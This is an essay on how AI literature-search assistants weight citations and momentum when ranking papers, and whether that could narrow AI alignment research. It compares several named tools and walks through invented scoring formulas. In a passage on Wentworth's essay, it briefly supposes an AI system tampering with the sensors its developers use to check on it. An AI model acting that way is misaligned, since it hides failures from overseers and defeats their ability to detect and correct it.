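# Popularity-Weighted Literature Ranking and the Direction of AI Alignment Research

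## How an AI research assistant decides which papers to show

An AI research assistant uses a language model to find, select and summarise scientific papers for a person or for another AI system that carries out research. Every assistant needs a rule for ordering the papers, and that rule always includes relevance to the question. Some assistants also count how many citations a paper has or how much attention it is currently getting. In popularity-weighted ranking, a paper's score rises with citations or attention as well as with relevance.

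Ranking papers by citations is useful because a query can match thousands of papers, more than anyone has time to read, and citations are a readily available sign that other researchers found a paper useful. In a young field, though, the most cited approach may not be the right one. If most researchers in such a field use similar tools to choose their reading, the tools may also influence what the field works on next. Some people worry about this in AI alignment.

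### Alignment research and the lack of a settled paradigm

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the literature defines alignment in many ways, some of them incompatible. It adds that most current work concerns only behaviour, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Alignment is narrower than AI safety. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses "alignment" for the technical problem at the core of safety, which also includes organisational processes and governance standards.

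The approaches vary a good deal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly catalogue from the group Arb Research, describes dozens of them, including:

- post-training, which adjusts a finished model's behaviour through further training;
- reverse engineering, which tries to work out what computation a network performs internally;
- debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones;
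- agent foundations, which looks for mathematical definitions of things like agency and optimisation.

These lines of research also differ in size. The catalogue estimates, very roughly, that more than 500 staff work on post-training and similar methods. It lists 33 outputs for reverse engineering, 10 for agent foundations and 6 for debate. Each entry took about two hours to compile, and the catalogue acknowledges that it mostly captures work that already fits into a paper, so it probably understates the size of the more unusual lines of research.

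A research paradigm is the set of problems, methods and standards of success that a research community shares. The term in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes a paradigm in his narrower sense as an exemplary piece of research that suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. Before a science has a paradigm, rival schools with different procedures spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Consensus forms when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that it wins over the other schools' adherents.

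Many people in alignment think their field is still at the earlier stage. *Disagreements about alignment*, a forum essay, reports that the phrase "AI Alignment is pre-paradigmatic" is common in the community, and argues that researchers may therefore disagree about which research agendas could work at all. They also disagree about whether alignment is achievable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. Standards of evidence are unsettled too. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The result is only indicative because one person coded the papers, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing any such check is still only 28%.

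*What just happened?*, another online essay, argues instead that a paradigm did form over the last decade. It calls this paradigm "pragmatic alignment" and holds that it helped the three leading AI companies build more capable systems. Both descriptions can be true, because one approach can employ most of the people in a field that still disputes whether it addresses the real problem. In that case, a paper's citation count partly measures how many researchers share its approach, which makes it a weaker guide to whether the approach is right.

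### From question to summary

Assistants differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same sequence. OpenScholar is a convenient example because its developers documented every stage (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024).

Before anyone asks a question, the assistant's developers build an index, which is a searchable store of documents. OpenScholar's index holds 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of 250 words. A document outside the index cannot appear in an answer unless the assistant also searches elsewhere, as OpenScholar does through a web search engine and an academic one.

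The user types a question in ordinary language. A language model turns it into keywords or several narrower queries, because keyword search works poorly with long questions.

In the retrieval step, the assistant gathers candidate papers, usually through keyword search and embedding search. Keyword search looks for documents that contain the words of the query. Embedding search uses a neural network to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The assistant converts the query in the same way and takes the passages whose embeddings are closest to it; OpenScholar takes 100. Suppose a user asks about AI systems that resist being switched off. A keyword search may miss a paper that uses only the technical term "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown), but an embedding search has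 a good chance of finding it.

Embedding search is fast but rough because the developers compute the numbers for every passage in advance, without knowing the query. A second model then re-ranks the results by taking the query together with each candidate passage and giving the pair a relevance score. Doing this for 234 million passages would take far too long, but a few hundred is manageable. Some systems use a general-purpose language model for this step instead. *LitLLM* (2024), a toolkit for writing literature reviews, gives the model numbered abstracts and prompts it to return only their order of relevance.

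**Selection.** Only the passages at the top of the re-ranked list reach the model that writes the answer. OpenScholar also allows at most three passages from any one paper, which stops a single source from filling the list. *Local-to-Global Sentence-Level Graph Reranking for Scientific Synthesis* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can only draw on what the re-ranker has selected. If the cut falls after the tenth passage, the eleventh cannot affect the answer.

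Finally, a language model writes an answer from the selected passages, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that this allows the answer to rest on identifiable sources instead of whatever the model absorbed in training. OpenScholar's model drafts an answer, generates up to three comments on the draft, and revises it. If a comment points to missing material, the system searches again. The second search uses the same retrieval and ranking as the first, so it can fill a gap in the answer while leaving any bias in the ranking uncorrected.

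A reader can scroll through a list of search results to see the lower-ranked papers, but a summary does not show which papers it left out. Summaries are also not meant to be complete. Ai2 (2025), a Seattle research institute that builds several of these tools, describes summaries as overviews and says that if a reader gets one prominent paper from an area, it is acceptable to neglect the others.

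### Where popularity can enter

A paper's popularity can mean its citation count, which is the total number of citations it has received so far, or its momentum, which is how fast it is gaining citations or attention now. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses c_t for the number of new citations a paper receives in year t after publication. The citation count after N years is then the sum c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N, and momentum is roughly the last term, c_N.

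A common shortcut is to divide a paper's citation count by its age. *Building a Better Search Engine for Semantic Scholar* (Feldman, 2020) lists this ratio among the inputs to the ranking model of Semantic Scholar, Ai2's free academic search engine. Because the ratio is a lifetime average, it can hide a recent drop in citations. A twenty-year-old paper with 1,000 citations scores 50 a year even if nobody has cited it since 2020.

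Either quantity can affect the result well before any final ranking. When OpenScholar queries Semantic Scholar by keyword, it takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword, and any other paper has to reach the re-ranker by another route. Assistants that follow references also favor highly cited papers, even though no formula includes popularity. If the software collects whatever the first batch of papers cites, a paper with many citations is more likely to be collected, and a paper with none can't be found this way.

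Citations enter the ranking most visibly through the re-ranking formula, where developers can add a citation term to the relevance score, as in OpenScholar and Ai2's Paper Finder. Developers can also train a ranking model on users' clicks, so that the weight given to citations is learned from the data. This is less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to clean the click data. Feldman kept a search session only if the clicked papers beat all the unclicked ones on at least one of five measures, including citation count. The filter removed about a third of the data and improved the search engine's performance on the team's own test, but results failed that test if they followed neither citation order nor date order.

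Popularity can also enter through the language model's own choice. *Medea*, a biomedical research agent, has a search tool that passes citation counts along with abstracts to later steps, where a model could take them into account without being told to. Removing the counts might not be enough, because a model may be able to guess which papers are highly cited. Tong and colleagues gave language models the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no special training for the task, was right on 81.6% of pairs, counting only answers that held when the two papers swapped places. The test papers came out no later than 2024, so the model may have remembered some of the famous ones. The test also didn't measure whether the model prefers popular papers when asked to judge relevance.

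The last route is a training reward, which bypasses the ranking of papers. Tong and colleagues built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, and trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. They then used it to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research ideas. The Thinker produces a group of ideas for each starting paper, the Judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They treat citations as a measure of what a research community judges worthwhile over the long run, and matching by year at least stops older papers from winning because of their age. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trains an idea generator with a learned impact reward, and reports that evaluators more often judged the resulting ideas impactful. Because the evaluation also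 weights citations, this result is good evidence that the training moved ideas towards what gets cited, but weaker evidence that it made them better.

### A worked example

An invented formula shows how much a citation term can do:

score = w_r × relevance + w_c × log10(1 + citations) / 4

Relevance runs from 0 to 1. The weights w_r and w_c add up to 1 and set how much relevance and citations each count. The logarithm keeps heavily cited papers from dominating the ranking, since each tenfold rise in citations adds about the same amount. Dividing by 4 puts the citation term at about 1 for a paper with 10,000 citations.

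In an invented example, Paper A has a relevance of 0.80 and 1,000 citations. Paper B fits the question better, with a relevance of 0.90, but has only 5 citations. Before weighting, their citation terms are 0.75 and 0.19.

| Weights (relevance, citations) | Paper A | Paper B | Comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.69 | A |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | B |

The order flips when the citation weight reaches about 0.15. Users would have no way of noticing, since both settings produce a sensible-looking list.

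Even a small weight on citations can strongly affect the ranking. Suppose every paper that survives retrieval has a relevance between 0.8 and 0.9, which is plausible once the search has removed obvious mismatches. If relevance has a weight of 0.9 and citations, scored from 0 to 1, have a weight of 0.1, then relevance can separate two papers by at most 0.09 and citations by up to 0.10, so citations can influence the order about as much as relevance does.

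The assistant could also split the citation weight in two, with 0.15 for total citations and 0.15 for citations gained in the past year, both on the same logarithmic scale. If A has gained none this year and all five of B's are new, B ranks above A, 0.69 to 0.67. If A is still gaining 100 a year and B's five are old, A ranks above B, 0.75 to 0.66. Momentum therefore helps B only if B is already gaining citations. The main beneficiary is a third paper, C, which is two months old and has a relevance of 0.80 and 200 citations. C scores 0.73 under either formula, which puts it behind A when only total citations count, but ahead of both A and B when momentum counts and A has stopped gaining citations. A momentum term can thus replace old favourites with current ones without improving the rank of a neglected paper.

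The stakes are low for a single reader, who may miss B today but hear of it from a colleague next month. They are higher if A is a standard post-training method, B is an odd idea from agent foundations, and thousands of researchers and automated agents get their reading from similar formulas. They would all miss B, and those who cite A would raise its score further, a process that sociologists of science call cumulative advantage. Would such widespread use of these scores change which alignment ideas people pursue?

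## Three views of what popularity ranking would do to alignment research

One view is that ranking papers by popularity would entrench the approaches that already dominate alignment research. Another is that popularity is useful information, and that without it researchers would make worse choices about what to read. A third is that ranking matters little, because funding, jobs and the difficulty of the problems already determine what people work on.

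### Ranking would entrench the current paradigms

According to this argument, cumulative advantage starts when work that produces measurable results quickly gets early attention, and citation-weighted ranking then extends that work's lead.

An invented example shows why early attention might be a poor guide to merit. Suppose 100 researchers work on each of two equally promising approaches. One approach has a benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score), so each researcher can finish a paper every six months. On the other, a paper takes three years. After three years, the fast approach has 600 papers, most of them old enough to have been cited, while the slow approach has 100 new papers and no citations. An assistant that gives any weight to citations or momentum when a newcomer asks what to read therefore favours the fast approach, even though the two are equally promising.

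*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, by an anthropologist and a psychologist (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), gives the best-developed account of how such a lead could narrow a whole field. They warn of scientific monocultures, in which one way of producing knowledge spreads through a research area at the expense of the alternatives. The metaphor comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but makes the crop more vulnerable to pests. This can happen in research without anyone intending it. When some methods are cheaper or more prestigious, more people use them, and the questions those methods can answer come to dominate. In their example, as online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires about people's own behaviour became more common than direct measurements of it, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

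The alignment equivalent might be experiments on existing language models. An AI agent can run one in an afternoon and get a score, whereas a conceptual question in agent foundations may give it no score to improve. If agents do more of the research, the literature could fill up with work that suits them.

Messeri and Crockett also explain why researchers might not notice the narrowing. They describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They cite studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations then overestimated their own knowledge. Reading lists could have a similar effect, since a researcher who has just read a fluent summary of forty papers may feel that they have surveyed the field. The narrowing would then be hard to correct, because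 researchers wouldn't complain about the absence of papers they had never heard of.

Messeri and Crockett argue that monocultures remain a risk even when every user is competent, because scientists who use AI produce more, so their work makes up a growing share of all research. Adopting AI at one stage of research also increases demand for it at others. If AI speeds up data collection and analysis, there will be more papers, and scientists will need more help from AI to read and review them. Scientists would then rely more on ranking even if none of them particularly liked the rankings.

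But their argument is about AI tools in general, and tools that search and summarise the literature are only one of four types they discuss. They don't single out citation weights as a cause.

People who build research agents have given a similar warning. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) describe cooperating AI agents that propose ideas, check the literature, run analyses and write papers. They borrow Kuhn's term "normal science", meaning routine puzzle-solving within an accepted paradigm, and worry that agents running whole research cycles could lead to "perpetual normal science". Agents trained on broadly similar literature may tend to produce papers that conform to it, and scientists who need publications have a reason to let them because such papers are easy to generate. Later agents would then train on those papers and pick up the same tendency,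 possibly more strongly.

Some of this worry comes from experience. In several trials, Denario had difficulty proposing new research questions. In a materials-science test with ten prompts, two runs failed completely and the other eight each scored one out of three for novel insight. Denario used models from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how original current agents are. But the feedback argument doesn't depend on them. A more capable agent could still prefer familiar problems if its training and its reading both steer it toward them.

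Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to shared training data. A citation-weighted ranker would add a second bias in the same direction, because an agent that had learned mostly from the popular literature would then retrieve more of it. They come closest to discussing ranking when they warn that coherence, plausibility and "citation density" may be taken as substitutes for theoretical depth. They also think developers can design against the problem, for example by making agents less biased towards normal science and keeping human scientists involved. Ranking should be one of the easier parts to fix, because a developer can change a citation weight in minutes but can't easily change what a model learned in training.

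Alignment may be more exposed to this than most fields. A chemist who adopts a bad method because it is popular will usually find out when the reaction fails. Alignment researchers disagree about whether methods that work on today's systems will work on much more capable ones, and they may not be able to test this in advance. A popular but mistaken approach could therefore go uncorrected for longer.

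### Popularity is useful information

The case for popularity ranking starts from the fact that nobody can read everything. Messeri and Crockett criticize AI tools for digesting the literature, but they provide much of the background to this case. They report that scientists want these tools because the literature is growing exponentially and varies in quality. They also explain that people understand far more as a group than alone because they divide the intellectual work and rely on one another's expertise. This only works if people can tell whom to trust, and citation counts give newcomers a crude way to do that.

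A pooled judgement can also be much more accurate than any one person's. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows this in the simplest case. Suppose 101 researchers each judge which of two papers is more worthwhile, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Researchers do influence each other, which weakens the effect. If n judgements have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

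n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between their judgments, 101 researchers are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the majority is right roughly 73% of the time. This is a large drop, but the group still does better than a single reader. Citations are messier than votes, because people cite work they disagree with and can't cite work they never found. The real benefit is probably smaller than in this example and depends on how far citers follow each other.

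Defenders of popularity ranking can also argue that researchers would still filter by popularity without it. Most would presumably read what their colleagues recommend, what appears at the main conferences and what well-known people write. These sources cover far fewer papers than an index like OpenScholar's, so an assistant that gives some weight to citations could still show a researcher more obscure work than they would have found alone.

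Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues make a version of this argument for research agents, alongside their warning about homogenisation. They say that Denario can point researchers to concepts they didn't know, and that language models can resurface forgotten ideas and draw analogies between distant disciplines. In one example, Denario applied methods from quantum physics and machine learning to astrophysical data. Denario also makes risky ideas quicker and cheaper to try. It produced a paper in about 30 minutes for around $4, whereas a graduate student might hesitate to spend months on something that may never be publishable. In alignment, an agent could give a neglected proposal a quick first test that nobody would have funded.

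But these benefits come from broad search and cheap experiments, and weighting by citations works against them. An embedding search may find the forgotten paper, but the citation term can then push it below the cutoff. A defender of popularity ranking could reply that citations should only break ties between equally relevant papers.

The strongest reason to keep some popularity signal may be that agents make it easy to produce papers in bulk. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues fear that low-quality work will overwhelm both publishers and readers. Relevance scores do little to filter it out, since a paper with no substance can match a query perfectly. A citation is at least weak evidence that somebody else found the paper worth mentioning. But Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues also point out that people who generate papers in bulk can use them to cite their own earlier work. Citations may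 therefore become less reliable just as readers come to need them more.

### Other causes set the agenda

The third answer comes from a long-running argument within alignment. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) wrote that his hope for a productive paradigm was "basically dead". He thinks that most of the field is "streetlighting", meaning that researchers work on problems they can make progress on instead of the ones that matter most for human survival. The term comes from the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth mostly takes this as given and tries to explain how it happened, but his explanation doesn't involve how people search the literature.

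Wentworth's argument is mainly about a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when humans can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate. He gets some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he is producing something, but whether his work matters for human survival is very hard to measure. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up on the easier problems, whether or not those are valuable. Wentworth grants that under this model the easy problems could also be the right ones.

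Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because many newcomers avoid the hard problems from the start. A third character, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its developers use to check on it, which could make some failures undetectable. She sees no way to start on this problem, turns back to something easier and later finds a justification for doing so. Wentworth blames much of this on recruitment, arguing that student clubs bring in people who lack the technical background needed to start on such problems, roughly that of a physics postdoc.

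AI companies add a selection effect of their own. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. One expert advises the executive that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while another holds views that someone could, with some effort, interpret as permitting it. The executive adopts the second expert's theory as the company's official approach.

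This story is hypothetical, but *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a real case with some of the same features. A team there was building WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet. The team's leader argued that this was alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The essay suggests that people in the field want to work on whatever feels important, and that projects that seem important also tend to bring money, prestige and closeness to power. This is one insider's interpretation of colleagues' motives, but the incentives it describes are plausible, and they would exist without any search tools.

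If this view is right, removing the citation term from every research assistant would change very little. Bob would still get his grant, and companies would still hire people to work on methods they can use in products. Post-training papers would have high citation counts mostly because many of the jobs are in post-training.

But Wentworth's account also supports the entrenchment argument, because it explains how easy work gets ahead, and a citation-weighted ranker could pass that lead on to the next group of researchers. The disagreement is about how much ranking adds to existing pressures. The answer may also change over time, because an automated agent has no career to protect and doesn't need to win grants. Some of Wentworth's mechanisms therefore apply to it only through the people who instruct it, and its choice of reading might matter more than a human's.

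### Is convergence bad?

Many researchers reject Wentworth's premise. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* says that the field, including many agent-foundations approaches, is growing every year, and that the essay is wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A commenter on the essay says only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates. The reviewer's main objection is that much of the so-called streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". If two problems are about equally important, it makes sense to work on the one where progress is possible. The reviewer accepts that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy, but reads most of the essay as a complaint that other researchers have different tastes.

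The same review repeats a point by another commenter, Leo Gao, that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied in the discussion that the amount of poor work bothered him less than the fact that it spread most successfully. His reply makes the dispute much more relevant to citation ranking, which rewards work that spreads.

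Another comment replied with examples from the history of AI capabilities. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone initially noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size and data. Both now look like some of the most important work of the period. The examples support the view that a field can find the right direction despite misdirected attention. They also weaken the case for popularity ranking, because an assistant that weighted early attention would have steered readers away from the work that turned out to matter. But both are famous successes picked in hindsight, so they can't show how often neglected papers deserve more attention.

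Some of the critics go further and see convergence on workable methods as a sign of health. Wentworth had also wanted alignment to acquire a shared paradigm, but a different one. Several commenters argue that experiments on real models expose researchers' mistakes, whereas long chains of abstract reasoning can go wrong without anyone noticing. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a researcher who passes up tractable work might spend years on a hard problem that turns out not to matter.

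*What just happened?* gives this side some support, even though it is scathing about the dominant approach to alignment. It accepts that companies have come much closer to general AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which was one of that approach's founding predictions. On this evidence, convergence directed a lot of effort towards the right kind of system, neural networks, although it doesn't follow that researchers were using the right methods.

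The essay also gives an example of what a field can lose through convergence. Its author now favours using agent foundations to align neural networks. According to the essay, the field's early framing excluded this combination because it presented practical work on neural networks and efforts to understand intelligence as opposing strategies. Few researchers are inclined to cite an idea like that, so citation ranking would be unlikely to bring it more attention.

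A more favourable review of Wentworth's essay questions an assumption both sides tend to make, that alignment is a single problem to be solved. The reviewer would rather the field aim for deep scientific understanding, and thinks people with good enough research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. If understanding is the aim, a method that already works gives a weaker reason for everyone to adopt it.

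### Where the views disagree

None of these sources tests the claim about alignment directly. Messeri and Crockett write about AI tools across science, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues write about research agents, and Wentworth writes about alignment but not about ranking. Any conclusion about what citation ranking does to alignment research is therefore an inference from evidence about other things. The main factual disagreements are these:

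1. **How many assistants weigh citations.** If few do, or if the weights rarely change what people read, there is less reason to fear entrenchment through the ranking formula.
2. **Whether language models favour well-known papers unprompted.** If they do, removing the citation term won't remove the bias.
3. **Whether ranking by popularity creates popularity.** The entrenchment argument needs a high position to bring a paper extra citations. If it does, citers are also less independent, and pooling their judgements is less useful.
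4. **How often citation counts miss important ideas.** Occasional misses might be an acceptable price for a good filter. They would be much more worrying if they were concentrated among unconventional papers.
5. **How easily people can manufacture citations and attention.** The cheaper this is, the weaker the case for popularity as a sign of quality.
6. **Whether AI has narrowed or widened science so far.** Messeri and Crockett's argument leads one to expect narrowing, while people who stress AI's ability to find obscure work expect the opposite. If neither has happened, ranking may well be a minor cause.
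7. **How much alignment research a citation ranker covers.** Citations can't pool judgements about work that has no citation record.
8. **What changes when agents do the research.** Agents that share training data and reading lists may make the same mistakes, which would make neglected ideas harder to recover.
9. **How much variety the field needs.** Models of scientific communities can help show when convergence is efficient and when it comes too early. Even a proven narrowing effect would do little harm if alignment researchers have already found the right methods.

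## Which AI research assistants weigh citations, and which do not

Most large literature search tools whose makers explain their ranking give some weight to citations. Some makers describe that weight as modest, and others don't disclose how large it is. A few tools seem to rank by relevance alone, but their results can still favor cited papers if the search engines that supply their candidates do.

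### Search tools that count citations

Ai2 released Paper Finder in March 2025 and explained how it ranks papers. A language model first scores each candidate paper for relevance. A formula then combines that score with other information about the paper, and ranks recent and highly cited work higher. If the query contains a word such as "classic", "central" or "recent", the formula gives less weight to relevance and more to that other information. Someone who asks for the classic papers on corrigibility presumably wants this, but someone who just asks about corrigibility also gets a list that favours highly cited papers.

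Citations also help a paper before the formula applies. Paper Finder adds papers cited in many of the passages from its first search. The language model then judges a paper's relevance from its title, abstract, matching passages and any retrieved passages from other papers that cite it. A well-cited paper may therefore have more text in its favour.

Paper Finder's exhaustive mode can turn up new papers that nobody has cited yet, because it also looks for papers that cite the relevant ones it has already found. The default mode is faster and skips these follow-up rounds, so users have to ask for the exhaustive search. Ai2 put a frozen copy of the code online in August 2025, so outsiders can inspect the ranking, although the live version may differ.

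Consensus, a commercial assistant, treats citations as one of several signs of a paper's quality. Tay (2025), a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes its search process in a review, *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*. A first search gathers about 1,500 papers by keyword and meaning. A second pass reorders them by how well they match the query and, in the company's words, "by how strong the research is", which it estimates from citation count, publication date and journal reputation. A last pass optimises the top 20. *Consensus upgrades academic research platform with advanced semantic search and AI tools*, an undated case study by Elastic, a supplier, adds that version 2.0 of Consensus also used "velocity of citations", another name for momentum. Tay doesn't mention velocity, so it is unclear whether the current system uses it.

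This re-ranking can determine most of what a user sees. In one of Tay's examples, the most thorough mode of Consensus found 573 eligible papers and selected 50. Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (2025) notes that users can't see how the system makes this selection, and that the 51st paper might have been crucial. Tay also warns that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the newer papers that refute them. In alignment, ranking by citations could put the paper that introduced a safety technique above the one that showed how to defeat it.

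Semantic Scholar's ranking matters beyond its own website because other assistants, including Paper Finder and OpenScholar, send it queries. In 2020 its engineers described two stages at which citations affect the ranking. The first search narrows about 190 million papers to 1,000 and boosts highly cited papers. A trained model then re-ranks the 1,000 using 22 inputs, three of them based on citations. The match between the query and the title matters most. For every input except a paper's age, Feldman and the team decided in advance whether it would raise or lower a paper's score, so the model could learn how much citations should help a paper but presumably not that they should hurt it.

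Feldman also gives an example of the clicks that the team removed from the training data. A search for "deep learning" returns three equally relevant papers, from 1990, 2000 and 2015, with 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000 citations respectively. The team treats a click on the 2000 paper as noise because that paper is neither the newest nor the most cited. Feldman admits that the example is a bit of a straw man. Still, an expert who chose that paper for its method would look the same in the data as someone who clicked by accident. The team published the model as *The Semantic Scholar Search Reranker*, so anyone can test how it treats citations.

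Keenious, a search tool for students and researchers, orders results by relevance first. It then makes "modest" adjustments for citations, recency, publication type and other signals. These adjustments are meant to reorder only papers of similar relevance. An older help page, Keenious' *Result Insights*, gave the maximum recency boost as 5%, which would lift a score of 0.86 to just over 0.90.

Keenious also uses field-weighted citation impact, which compares a paper's citations with those of papers of the same field, year and type. This keeps a mathematics paper from ranking below a machine-learning paper just because mathematicians cite less. It would probably do little for neglected approaches within alignment, because a broad category such as "artificial intelligence" could include both post-training and agent foundations.

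### Tools that inherit a ranking

Tay thinks explicit ranking by research quality is still fairly rare among newer AI search tools, many of which rank purely by similarity of meaning. It is hard to tell whether some tools rank by quality. For example, Undermind, which Tay rates as one of the best, reveals almost nothing about how it searches.

A tool that ignores citations may still depend on one that weighs them. Scholar Labs, an AI feature that Google launched in November 2025, breaks a research question into topics and searches Google Scholar for each (Google, 2025). Tay (2025), in *Scholar Labs Early Review*, tested it within a day of the launch. It ran several queries, seemed to evaluate the results one by one, and explained why each selected paper was relevant. It stopped after the top 300 results, or sooner if it had found 50 relevant papers.

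That evaluation need not use citations, but Google Scholar ranks documents by their text, authors and place of publication, and by "how often and how recently" others have cited them. If the 300 candidates come from that ranking, as Tay assumes, Scholar Labs never evaluates a relevant paper ranked 301st. Google doesn't publish how it weights these factors, and Scholar Labs may have changed since Tay's test.

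A cutoff like this can exclude many relevant papers. Tay cites a study in which Google Scholar's index contained 97.2% of the relevant papers, but a realistic query retrieved only 72.6%, and 46.4% were among the first 1,000 results. Citation weighting is one possible reason, and another is that Google Scholar lacks many of the search options that specialist databases offer.

ResearchRabbit asks the user for a few starting papers and ranks others by how closely they connect to these through shared references and citations, shared authors and similar meaning. A paper with no citations can rank well if it cites the same work as the starting papers. People who start from different papers also get different lists, which should make it harder for one set of popular papers to dominate. But if two schools seldom cite each other, a user who starts in one may not find the other. For example, someone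 who starts from three papers on post-training might never see work on agent foundations.

| Tool | How citations count | How time counts | Date of description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ai2 Paper Finder | In the final formula, and more for queries such as "classic" | Favours recent papers | March 2025 |
| Consensus | In re-ranking about 1,500 papers, with journal reputation | Favours recent papers; version 2.0 also used momentum | November 2025; version 2.0 undated |
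| Semantic Scholar | In the first search and again in re-ranking | Favours recent papers; uses citations divided by age | 2020 |
| Google Scholar | One of several factors, with no published weight | Considers how recently others cited the paper | Undated |
| Scholar Labs | Probably through Google Scholar's ranking | Probably through Google Scholar's ranking | November 2025 |
| Keenious | Modest adjustment among similarly relevant papers | Small boost that fades with age | Undated |
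| ResearchRabbit | Through links shared with the starting papers | Not part of its stated relevance measure | Undated |

Several of these tools reward recency. Unlike momentum, a recency boost helps any new paper, even one with no citations, which partly offsets the advantage of older, well-cited work. Ranking by both citations and recency most disadvantages older papers with few citations.

### Does counting citations improve the results?

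Semantic Scholar's users seemed to prefer the new ranking to the old one. When the team tested the two, people using the new ranking clicked about 8% more often, and on results nearer the top. But the new model differed from the old one in many ways, so the test can't show whether citations helped.

Basseri, Protopapas and colleagues (2026), in *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals*, tested citations separately. They took 14,735 sentences from review papers in astrophysics, earth science and planetary science, and removed the citations. A search system had to find the papers each sentence had cited from a collection of 52,618 papers. The main measure was recall, the share of the cited papers that appear among the top results. Their best embedding search using only the text had a recall of 76% in the top 25.

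They then combined the text ranking with a second ranking, either by citation count or by recency. Each paper's score depended on its position in both lists:

score = w_1 / (60 + text rank) + w_2 / (60 + second rank)

The main system uses the constant 60, which keeps the first few places from counting for too much. Even a weight of 0.1 on citations has a noticeable effect. Suppose a search finds 100 papers, and the tenth paper in the text ranking is the most cited while the fifth is the least cited. With weights of 0.9 on the text ranking and 0.1 on citations, the tenth paper would move just above the fifth.

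In tests that varied the weights in steps of 0.1, adding either citations or recency generally lowered recall, and the best setting gave most of the weight to the original text ranking. Adding a keyword ranking raised recall slightly, so the method of combining lists didn't cause the drop.

This result is stronger evidence because the test should have favoured citation weighting. The system had to predict which papers experts cite, and highly cited papers are by definition the ones that people cite most. But once the search had found papers on the right subject, their popularity didn't help identify the ones the reviewers had chosen. Basseri and colleagues suggest that review authors look for foundational and relevant work rather than the most cited or newest papers.

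I would expect the result to carry over only partly to alignment.

 

The test's queries were single sentences from reviews of established sciences, each making a specific claim. A newcomer who asks what to read about AI oversight has a much vaguer question, and popularity might help more there. The test also didn't try citation weights below 0.1.

The use of human reference lists as the target is also open to question. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had a language model grade each reference in 250 computer science preprints from June 2025 for topical relevance, on a scale of 0 to 100. Only 51% of the human references scored 60 or more, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers in lists of the same length produced by the best AI re-rankers.

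Part of the gap comes from whom people cite. About 5.1% of the human references shared an author with the citing paper or were by a direct collaborator, compared with about 2% for the best re-rankers. That share is too small to explain most of the gap. People also cite famous architectures, standard algorithms and software they used, and the abstracts of those papers often have little to do with the citing paper's topic.

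Nearly everyone who uses a popular benchmark or training method cites it, with good reason, but this makes citation counts harder to interpret. In alignment, a high count may mean that a paper supplied a convenient tool. An assistant that treats the count as a sign of importance would therefore favour papers that supply tools over those that make arguments.

The 51% figure needs some caution because the grader saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper, and Sahu and colleagues didn't check its grades against human ones. The re-rankers also compared the full text of the citing paper with titles and abstracts, so their task was nearly the same as the grader's. A human author may cite a paper for a lemma in its fourth section, which neither the grader nor the re-rankers would have seen.

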